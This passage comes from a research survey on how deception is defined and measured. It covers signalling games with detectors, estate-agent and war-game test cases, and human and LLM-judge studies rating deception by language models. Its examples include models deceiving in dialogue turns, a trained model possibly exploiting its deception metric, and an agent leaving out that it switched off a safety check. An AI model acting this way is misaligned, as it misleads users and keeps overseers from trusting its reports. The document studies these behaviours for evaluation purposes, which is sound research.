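Sarkadi and colleagues made their program public, so anyone can study how it predicts whether a lie will work and use the method to guard against deception or to deceive. The danger from this program is probably small, because someone has to write its beliefs about the target by hand.

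A detector can remain useful after publication, even though deceivers may learn to avoid it. The checks in Alon and colleagues' ultimatum game restrain even a sender that knows exactly how they work, and a deceiver that knows how reliable a detector is may lie less often.

### Signalling games with evidence

In an ordinary signalling game, the target can detect a false message only from what she already knows about the deceiver's habits. *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence* (Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu, 2018) adds a detector that sometimes raises an alarm when the message is false. The detector can be software or can represent the deceiver's own tendency to give off clues.

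The main example is a computer network that contains decoys, known as honeypots. Real machines normally look busy and decoys look idle, but the network's defender can fake either appearance. The defender is the deceiver, and the target is an attacker who has broken in.

1. Chance decides whether a machine is real or a decoy.
2. The defender makes it look busy or idle. A busy real machine and an idle decoy are honest, and the other two combinations are deceptive.
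3. The detector raises an alarm with probability β if the appearance is deceptive and with probability α if it is honest. For instance, the attacker may notice that all of a decoy's traffic comes from one automated source.
4. The attacker sees the appearance and whether there was an alarm, then attacks or withdraws.

The attacker wants to attack real machines and avoid decoys, while the defender wants the reverse. Faking an appearance doesn't reduce a player's payoff. If the detector's false-alarm rate α equals its detection rate β, an alarm carries no information, and deception is as undetectable as in an ordinary signalling game. If β is 1 and α is 0, the detector never makes a mistake. Detectability therefore varies between these extremes, whereas Sarkadi's table records it only as a yes or a blank.

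In equilibrium, the defender never reveals the truth about every machine, because the attacker would use that information against him. The equilibrium depends on how common decoys are. The table uses a detector with β = 0.9 and α = 0.3. The attacker's payoff is 15 higher from attacking a real machine than from leaving it alone, and 22 higher from leaving a decoy alone than from attacking it.

| Share of decoys | What the defender does | What the attacker does |
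|---|---|---|
| Under 9% | Makes all machines look alike, busy or idle | Attacks everything |
| 9–19% | Makes all machines look busy | Attacks everything |
| 19–67% | Mixes honest and deceptive appearances | Takes alarms into account |
| 67–83% | Makes all machines look idle | Withdraws from everything |
| Over 83% | Makes all machines look alike, busy or idle | Withdraws from everything |

Outside the middle row the defender pools, so the attacker learns nothing from a machine's appearance. The attacker also ignores the alarms. Suppose 15% of machines are decoys, all machines look busy, and the detector catches nine decoys in ten. An alarm raises the probability of a decoy to about 35%, but attacking is still worth more on average than withdrawing (0.65 × 15 ≈ 9.8 against 0.35 × 22 ≈ 7.6), so the detector has no effect on what the attacker does.

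In the middle row, both sides randomise. With 28% decoys, the defender fakes activity on about half of the decoys and makes about 9% of the real machines look idle. The attacker trusts a machine's appearance if there is no alarm, but acts against it five times in six after an alarm.

The main result concerns which mistakes the detector makes. Pawlick and colleagues call a detector aggressive if its false-alarm rate is higher than its rate of missed deceptions, and conservative if it is lower. When the attacker's two stakes are equal, aggressive detectors lead to mostly honest messages and conservative ones to mostly false messages. In the middle range, their formulas for the share of honest messages simplify to

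β / (α + β) for an aggressive detector

(1 − β) / (2 − α − β) for a conservative detector

The detectors in the next table are equally good by one common measure, because β − α is 0.6 for each. The last two columns follow from the paper's equilibrium formulas.

| Detector | Deceptions caught (β) | False alarms (α) | Honest messages | Target chooses correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 90% | 30% | 75% | 75% |
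| Equal error rates | 80% | 20% | Not fixed | 80% |
| Conservative | 70% | 10% | 25% | 75% |

The deceiver sends three times as many false messages with the conservative detector as with the aggressive one, but the target chooses correctly just as often. So a count of falsehoods can be a poor measure of how badly deception affects the target. The count can also shift sharply when the rates change slightly. Changing them from 81% and 21% to 79% and 19% cuts the share of honest messages from about 79% to 21%, while the target is still right about 79% of the time.

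A better detector sometimes helps the deceiver. In one of the paper's examples, 10% of machines are decoys, and the defender does best against the most accurate of three detectors. An attacker with a poor detector ignores it and attacks everything, including the real machines. An attacker with a good detector has reason to heed its alarms and sometimes withdraws from a real machine. When 40% are decoys, the defender does best against the least accurate detector. Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders who use decoys shouldn't always try to eliminate clues, because clues can deter an attack.

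The model fits fewer cases than its name suggests. It assumes that the deceiver wants the target to be wrong regardless of the truth, whereas an estate agent whose parquet is good wants the customer to believe him. It also classifies a message as deceptive only if the message is false, so the true remark about the shining parquet counts as honest. The detector's error rates are taken as given. Sarkadi reports relatively strong agreement among researchers that looking for such cues in people works only slightly better than chance. With β at 0.55 and α at 0.45, a target in the middle range would choose correctly only 55% of the time.

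Zhang and Zhu (2018), in *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception*, extend the idea to claims that can be false by degrees. Suppose a referee grades a student from 0 to 1 and wants an employer to overrate her. The referee's cost is

(a − (θ + b))² + k(r − θ)²

where θ is the student's true level, r is the grade in the letter, and a is the employer's estimate. The referee wants the estimate to be too high by b, and k sets how costly it is to exaggerate.

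In what Zhang and Zhu call an undeceivable region, the referee inflates every grade but gives better students higher ones. The employer can correct for the inflation and work out each student's true level, so she isn't misled even though every letter is false. With b = 1/8 and k = 0.1, the referee runs out of higher grades by a true level of about 0.31 and gives every student above that level the top grade. This is a deceivable region, where the employer can tell only that a student's level is somewhere in a range.

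The employer can then investigate. In an example where exaggeration carries a smaller penalty, she can learn from the wording of the letters only whether a student is above or below 0.25. An investigation that correctly identifies which half of that range the student is in 90% of the time reduces her expected squared error from 0.04 to 0.02. Zhang and Zhu measure detection by how much of the target's loss it prevents, which is more informative than a tick in a comparison table.

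### Extending the table

Sarkadi rated only the three dialogue models. The ratings below are this report's own, and they apply his criteria to four other approaches, adding "partly" where a yes or no would mislead. The listener's-loss row is about belief misalignment, Abdulhai and colleagues' measure of how far a conversation moves the target's beliefs from the truth.

| Approach | Explainability | Unintended deception | Uncertainty | Storytelling | Detection | Implementation |
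|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logical | Partly | Yes | No | No | No | Partly |
| Signalling | Yes | No | Yes | No | Partly | Partly |
| Causal | Yes | Yes | Partly | No | No | Yes |
| Listener's loss | Partly | No | Partly | Partly | No | Yes |

**Explainability.** A logical formula shows which conditions an act meets or fails, but not what would have stopped the deceiver. Signalling games explain why deceivers keep sending a signal and which payoffs would have to change to prevent it. Causal games identify the deceiver's reason for acting, and Sahbane and colleagues used them to train agents not to deceive. Belief misalignment measures how much deception occurs but not why, although developers can use it as a penalty in training.

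**Unintended deception.** Logicians can represent both intended and unintended deception by including or omitting the intention operator in their formulas. Signalling games and belief misalignment don't represent intention, so they can't distinguish the two. Ward and colleagues model the submarine and umpire examples but don't count them as deception, whereas the uncertainty model counts its unintended cases as deception. Two models can therefore both get a "yes" for this property even though they classify unintended cases in opposite ways.

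**Uncertainty.** In the logical definitions, an agent either believes something or doesn't. In signalling games, the target relies more on a signal that has been honest more often, and the deceiver weighs its average payoff. Causal games include chance and average payoffs but treat belief as yes or no. Belief misalignment uses degrees of belief, but its naive listener trusts every statement equally.

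**Storytelling.** The logical formulas apply to one statement at a time, signals have no internal structure, and causal games don't represent how one message supports another. Belief misalignment can measure deception in a story told over many turns, but it doesn't represent what makes the story convincing.

**Detection.** In van Ditmarsch's logic, a hearer can reject a statement that contradicts her beliefs, but this means only that she disbelieves it, not that she has detected deception. A signalling game with added evidence models the detector's error rates and the deceiver's response to them, but not the clues themselves. The deception check for causal games and the misalignment score are both used by an outside analyst who already knows the truth, so they don't help the target. The receiver in Alon and colleagues' model runs its own checks, so it would at least partly satisfy this property.

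**Implementation.** Sakama's logic programs implement some forms of dishonesty, but not the full modal definitions. Pawlick and colleagues calculated equilibria, which provide strategies for a game but not an agent that can hold a conversation. Sahbane and colleagues ran their check on agents trained in small games, and Abdulhai and colleagues applied their measure to conversations between language models.

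These ratings still depend on a list of properties that Sarkadi drew from dialogue models. The list omits a useful one, which is whether someone can apply the approach to a system she didn't build. Belief misalignment would do well on this because it needs only a transcript, the true facts and an estimate of what the target believes. The car dealer model would do badly because its explanations depend on beliefs and goals that a programmer wrote down.

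## Testing the definitions on shared cases and human judgements

A list of properties shows what a model can represent, but not whether the model classifies acts correctly. Researchers can check this by applying several definitions to the same act, or by asking people whether the act was deceptive.

### The six estate-agent cases

The table applies one definition from each family to the estate agent.

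- **Logic:** O'Neill's formula. The deceiver believes p is false and intends the target to believe p, and she does.
- **Dialogue:** Sarkadi and colleagues' definition. The deceiver intends to make the target believe something he believes is false, for the sake of a further goal.
- **Signalling:** Fallis and Lewis's account. The signal makes the target's probabilities less accurate, and the benefit to the deceiver explains why he sends it.
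- **Causal games:** Ward and colleagues' 2023 definition. The deceiver intends the target's decision, and she has a false belief that he doesn't share.
- **Lost reward:** the 2024 regret measure. The target does worse than she would have done by acting on her earlier beliefs.

The verdicts are this report's own. They rest on the assumptions that every customer except the carpenter takes the flat and is worse off for it, that only the customer with the noisy neighbours would have taken it anyway, and that the agent's two innocent mistakes are one-offs.

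| Case | Logic | Dialogue | Signalling | Causal games | Lost reward | Reason for the disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed lie | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Carpenter | No | Yes | No | No | No | Only the dialogue definition counts a failed attempt |
| Shining parquet | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | None |
| Noisy neighbours | Yes | No | No | Yes | No | The silence preserves a false belief but doesn't create one |
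| Mistaken renovation | No | No | No | No | Yes | Lost reward doesn't depend on what he believed |
| Garbled message | No | No | No | No | Yes | Lost reward doesn't depend on what he intended |

The noisy neighbours case divides the definitions most evenly. The signalling and lost-reward definitions don't count the agent's silence as deception, because they compare the customer with how she was when she arrived, and the silence hasn't changed her. The dialogue model doesn't count it either, because it covers only beliefs that the target acquires, not ones she already had. The causal definition does count it, because she would have turned the flat down if she had known about the noise. So does O'Neill's formula, which doesn't depend on where her belief came from.

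Small changes to the story would alter some verdicts. The signalling verdict on the shining parquet depends on the assumptions that the only question is whether the floor is good and that agents mention the shine more often when it is. The verdict on the mistaken renovation depends on the agent making the mistake only once. If he regularly repeats renovation stories without checking them because they earn him commission, Fallis and Lewis's account would probably count the habit as deception, because the benefit explains it.

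Whether the causal definition counts the garbled message as deception depends on the agent's motive. Suppose he admits to faults because customers trust a candid agent and sign. He intends her to sign, she signs, and she believes in a renovation that he knows never happened. All three conditions seem to hold, although he told her the truth and a transmission fault misled her. This is because the definition requires him to intend her decision but not her false belief.

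Definitions in the same family can disagree more than definitions in different families. Sobel's definition, like the lost-reward measure, concerns the listener's loss, but it would give the opposite verdict on four of the six cases. It would count the carpenter case as deception because it uses the belief that the deceiver expects to produce. It would also count the noisy neighbours case, because the agent could have shown the letters of complaint. It would not count the two innocent mistakes, although the verdict on the garbled message is less certain.

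The psychological definition that *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* adapts gives the same six verdicts as Sobel's. It covers any deliberate attempt to "create or maintain" a belief that the communicator considers false. The paper's narrower version for language models mentions only concealing or fabricating information, and omits the original's clause about manipulating information in other ways. The true remark about the shining parquet fabricates nothing, so under this version it is deceptive only if it counts as concealing the floor's poor quality.

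### The war game

In Ward and colleagues' war game, the deceiver is strong nine times in ten and always defends, while the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. The table gives four verdicts on a round in which the deceiver is weak. The first verdict comes from Ward and colleagues, and the other three are derived here from the definitions.

| Definition | Baseline | Result | Deception? |
|---|---|---|---|
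| Causal games | What the target would do if it knew the truth | It would attack, but it doesn't | Yes |
| Sobel | What the target would believe after a retreat | Its belief is further from the truth | Yes |
| Fallis and Lewis | What the target believed before the signal | Its probability for "strong" stays at 0.9 | No |
| 2024 regret | What the target would earn by acting on its earlier belief | It wouldn't have attacked anyway, so it loses nothing | No |

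Fallis and Lewis say of a similar case that a signal sent in every state is "simply uninformative". But the four definitions differ in both what they measure and their baselines. To see which difference matters, we can fix the measures of accuracy and reward and change only the baseline. Inaccuracy in the next table is −ln of the probability that the target gives to the true state, "weak". After a retreat, the target must give "weak" a probability of at least 0.5, or it wouldn't attack.

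| Baseline | Accuracy lost | Reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| The target's earlier belief | 2.30 − 2.30 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |
| What a retreat would have led to | At least 2.30 − 0.69 = 1.61 | 1 − 0 = 1 |

Both measures show no loss with the first baseline and a clear loss with the second, so the choice of baseline produces the split.

Using the earlier belief as the baseline has the strange consequence that a deceiver can stop counting as deceptive by bluffing more often. If the deceiver defended in only half of its weak rounds, defending would lower the target's probability for "weak" from 0.1 to about 0.05, which is misleading when the deceiver is weak. If it defends in all of its weak rounds, the probability stays at 0.1, so by this measure the target isn't misled. Similarly, an agent that succeeds at nine in ten tasks but reports success after every one wouldn't count as deceiving a user who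 already expected that success rate.

This has some merit, because a user who knows that one report in ten is false, and relies on the reports accordingly, isn't misled about how often they are false. But she still can't tell which report is false, and the agent perhaps could have told her.

Sobel calls what the weak deceiver does a bluff. An act is a bluff if it is deceptive and, had the target known the truth, the deceiver would have done better by acting differently. A target that knew the deceiver was weak would attack whatever the deceiver did, so the deceiver would get 1 for retreating and 0 for defending.

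If the target would have kept its belief at 0.9 even after a retreat, no signal could have made that belief more accurate, so there would be no deception by Sobel's definition.

### Whether intuitions can settle a definition

Most people would probably call the weak deceiver's bluff deceptive. This counts against the two definitions that don't classify it as deception, though how much depends on what the definition is for.

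Fallis and Lewis treat a single counterexample as enough to refute an account of what deception is. They admit that Skyrms's definition is fairly easy to apply, but compare relying on it to looking for lost keys under a lamppost because the light is better there.

Fallis and Lewis's own account shows how intuitions can conflict. The predatory firefly's flash and the street performer's empty cup change the probabilities in the same way, so a definition based only on such changes must count both as deceptive or neither. But the firefly seems to mislead the male, while the cup doesn't seem to mislead you. They first gave up the intuition about the firefly, then restored it in their later account, which also considers what a signal means. The conflict was useful because it suggested that the definition lacked something.

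Intuitions are less useful when people don't share them. Arico and Fallis note that theorists disagree about whether bald-faced lies, which deceive nobody and aren't meant to, are lies. A theorist who thinks they aren't won't accept them as counterexamples, so Arico and Fallis asked ordinary speakers about the disputed cases.

Ordinary usage may not follow a strict definition. Sobel describes an experiment by Coleman and Kay, who wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker intends to deceive. All three features affected whether people called the statement a lie. The speaker's belief mattered most, and the four stories that people most often classed as lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement was false. *Self-Deception* tested whether people's idea of deceiving oneself requires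 an intention, an earlier true belief, or success in acquiring a false belief. The answers didn't fit any definition made up of necessary and sufficient conditions. If the ordinary concept of deception is like this, any definition with three strict conditions will classify some cases differently than ordinary speakers do.

A definition can also be useful without matching the ordinary concept of deception. Park and colleagues define AI deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth. This covers a model that repeats a common misconception because its training data made the false sentence likely. Shkolnikov considers the definition useful for classifying risks, but too coarse to explain why a model produced one statement rather than another. A counterexample about motives is therefore a problem when the definition is used to explain a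 model's statements, but not necessarily when it is used to classify risks.

### Fifty people rate 1,500 interactions

Abdulhai and colleagues compared the 2024 regret measure with other people's judgements rather than their own intuitions. They used three scenarios: a house sale, a consultation with a nutritionist, and small talk between colleagues. Their formal model determined what the speaker would convey, and a language model put it into ordinary sentences. Each of 50 participants saw ten random interactions from each scenario, 1,500 in all, and rated how deceptive each one was from 1 to 5.

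The table shows how closely each measure correlated with the ratings, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no linear relationship. The last three rows are for language models acting as raters.

| Measure | Housing | Nutrition | Small talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task regret | 0.34 | 0.17 | 0.26 |
| Belief regret | 0.67 | 0.25 | 0.37 |
| Combined regret | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.19 |
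| LLaMA | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.07 |
| Google Bard | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

In every scenario, the effect on the listener's beliefs predicted the ratings better than the effect on her reward. This fits the traditional definition, which mentions false belief but not harm. It also counts against using task reward alone to measure what people mean by "deceptive".

Abdulhai and colleagues conclude that beliefs and reward both contribute, because the combined score did best. But they obtained that score by regression, which chooses the weights that best fit the ratings. On those same ratings, a combination of two measures can't do worse than either alone, and it will usually do a little better even if the second measure adds only noise. They don't report a test on separate ratings. The gain in housing, from 0.67 to 0.70, is small enough that it might disappear in such a test. The gains in the other two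 scenarios are larger.

Combined regret accounts for about half of the variation in ratings in housing, a quarter in small talk and a seventh in nutrition, based on the squared correlations. Abdulhai and colleagues suggest that the nutrition ratings were noisy because it was unclear how the listener would interpret the advice. Another possibility is that people consider a nutritionist's white lie deceptive even if it improves the patient's health, in which case task regret would be low for a lie that people rate as deceptive.

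### Twenty people rate 60 dialogues

For the October 2025 study, Abdulhai and colleagues recruited 20 people to rate whole dialogues between two language models, again from 1 to 5. The study used 15 dialogues from each of four tasks: persuading someone to view a house, giving nutrition advice, raising money for a charity, and Deal or No Deal, a game in which two agents divide up books, hats and balls.

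| Measure | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|
| Belief misalignment | 0.788 |
| Deceptive regret (2025 version) | 0.738 |
| Deception count | 0.672 |
| Falsehood count | 0.609 |
| Deception rating | 0.584 |

Belief misalignment, the change in the listener's distance from the truth, came first. Its lead is uncertain with only 60 dialogues. If they are independent, the usual 95% range for a correlation of 0.788 runs from about 0.67 to 0.87, which includes the score for deceptive regret. (A direct comparison of the two measures on the same dialogues could be more precise.)

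The 2025 version of deceptive regret ranking second is more surprising, because it can't distinguish teaching from deceiving. It could do so well only if the sample contained few dialogues in which an honest speaker corrected a mistaken listener, so the high correlations provide little evidence about such cases.

Abdulhai and colleagues also left links between features out of their tasks, because such links would have made it difficult for human raters to evaluate deception reliably. This excluded the kind of case that divides the definitions most sharply, such as the true remark about bathrooms that misleads a buyer about bedrooms. The study therefore doesn't show whether belief misalignment matches human judgements of such misleading truths.

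### The reported deception rates

The 2025 paper reports that models deceived in about 26% of dialogue turns by default, and at an average rate of 43% after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains models to give answers that people prefer. These rates are weak evidence about current systems because the models tested are now old: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, four versions of Llama 3.1, Gemma 2 and a Mistral model.

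The two percentages seem to measure different things, so the difference between them isn't good evidence that RLHF makes models more deceptive. The 26% matches the average deception count across the four tasks, 0.263, which means that a judge found about a quarter of the turns deceptive. The 43% matches the average belief misalignment, 0.426 when rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which is a score rather than a share of turns.

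The paper's table of default misalignment scores allows a fairer comparison. The two Llama models without this training average about 0.43 across the four tasks, and the six trained models about 0.41. The effect of training varies greatly by task. The larger Llama model's score rose from 0.20 to 0.67 on the task of selling a house viewing, while the smaller one's fell from 0.44 to 0.13 on nutrition advice.

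Even the average is hard to interpret. Abdulhai and colleagues say that raw misalignment in the house task generally runs from −1, where the buyer becomes much better informed, to 0.5. If they mapped that range evenly onto 0 to 1, a conversation that didn't change the accuracy of the buyer's beliefs would score 0.67. The task's average of 0.42 would then mean that buyers ended up better informed on average.

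The paper also reports a 77.6% reduction in deception after training. Abdulhai and colleagues trained the smaller Llama model on the house task with a penalty for misalignment, and it scored 0.11, compared with 0.49 for the standard instruction-tuned version. Its task reward was also lower (0.40 compared with 0.53), though both figures vary widely between dialogues. Because the training penalised the same measure used to report the reduction, the model could have lowered its score either by being more honest or by exploiting the measure's weaknesses, for example by offsetting a lie with an unimportant truth. Asking people to rate the trained model's dialogues would help distinguish between these explanations.

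### Language models as judges

Even the measures based on the listener's beliefs rely on a language model to estimate those beliefs. In one nutrition dialogue, the patient wants more protein and nothing else. After the nutritionist's first reply, which is only about protein, the model estimates that the patient has stopped believing in three other methods that boost energy. The estimated beliefs now match the patient's preferences exactly, so the model has probably confused the two. In the final estimate, the patient doubts that exercise boosts energy, although the nutritionist recommended it and the patient acknowledged its benefits. That error accounts for half of the dialogue's misalignment score of 0.33, which Abdulhai and colleagues present as a sign of moderate deception.

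For the deception count and rating, the judge is prompted to decide whether a response "intends to deceive", and so has to assess intention from the text. The differences in the 2025 study's results therefore reflect the gap between measuring effects and guessing intentions, as well as differences between formulas.

Judges have improved since GPT-4's correlations of 0.16 to 0.19 in 2024, although the newer studies use different tasks and statistics.

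- *DecepEval* (2026), a benchmark for language-model agents, reports that its judges agreed with the combined labels of human annotators in 97% of cases. Most disagreements concerned implicit concealment, to which the judges were more sensitive.
- *SWE-DeceptionBench* (2026), which covers software development, had two researchers label 100 responses. They agreed on 92% of one type and 90% of the other, and a third settled the rest. The best judge matched the final labels in 94% of cases.
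- *Lies We Can See* (2026) uses Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It was 0.79 between two people and 0.71 between people and the judge.

Kappa is more informative than percentage agreement when most cases have the same label. If people label 95 of 100 responses honest, a judge that calls every response honest agrees with them 95% of the time, but it finds no deception and its kappa is 0.

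Agreement between people and judges also depends on the instructions they share. In *SWE-DeceptionBench*, the researchers used the same criteria as the judge. For one type of case, these criteria count a response as deceptive if it substantially helps with a user's deceptive aim, even if it includes a warning. Under most of the definitions above, a model that openly helps a user deceive somebody else hasn't deceived the user. The 94% agreement shows that the judge can apply this rule, but doesn't test whether the rule is right.

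*Confidently Deceptive* (2026) left out the responses that its human raters had labelled "unclear", which are presumably the ones on which definitions differ. Of the remaining responses that its automatic monitor classed as non-deceptive, the human majority had still called about a fifth deceptive. The paper points out that agreement between judges doesn't measure accuracy, because these responses have no ground-truth label.

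*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) graded the same records with several judges. Every judge found more deception when the agent had instructions to deceive, and found that targets detected less of it when they trusted the agent more. But the levels the judges reported could differ substantially, particularly for judges that agreed poorly with people. A tester can therefore be more confident in a comparison between conditions than in an absolute rate, such as a model deceiving in, say, 26% of turns.

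### What agreement with raters can establish

Agreement with people's ratings is good evidence that a measure captures something they mean by "deceptive". This matters when a company tells the public that its model rarely deceives, because readers will understand the word in its ordinary sense. Abdulhai and colleagues acknowledge that raters interpret deception differently and recommend choosing a measure by its purpose. They suggest using belief misalignment to measure the effect on the listener, and judges' counts or ratings to measure deceptive intent in the speaker's language.

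Human ratings can miss distinctions that matter for safety. Raters might give the same score to a kind lie about a haircut and a false report that a backup exists, though only the second is likely to make someone lose data. If a model hides its aim well, a rater who reads only the conversation may judge it honest, and a measure that matches the rater's judgements will be wrong too. Such a rater also can't easily tell a strategic falsehood from a reflexive one, because the difference depends on what the model believes, as *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* points out.

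A measure can also be useful where it departs from ordinary usage. Guo and colleagues' measure, which compares an agent's report with the record, flags an agent that misread its results and sincerely reported success. Many people wouldn't call that agent deceptive, but someone who relies on the report still needs to know that it is false.

A measure of deception can agree with human judgements overall and still miss the cases that matter most. Suppose an agent writes 1,000 reports, and in ten of them it leaves out that it switched off a safety check. If people rate those ten as deceptive and the rest as honest, a measure that rates every report as honest still agrees with people on 99% of the reports.
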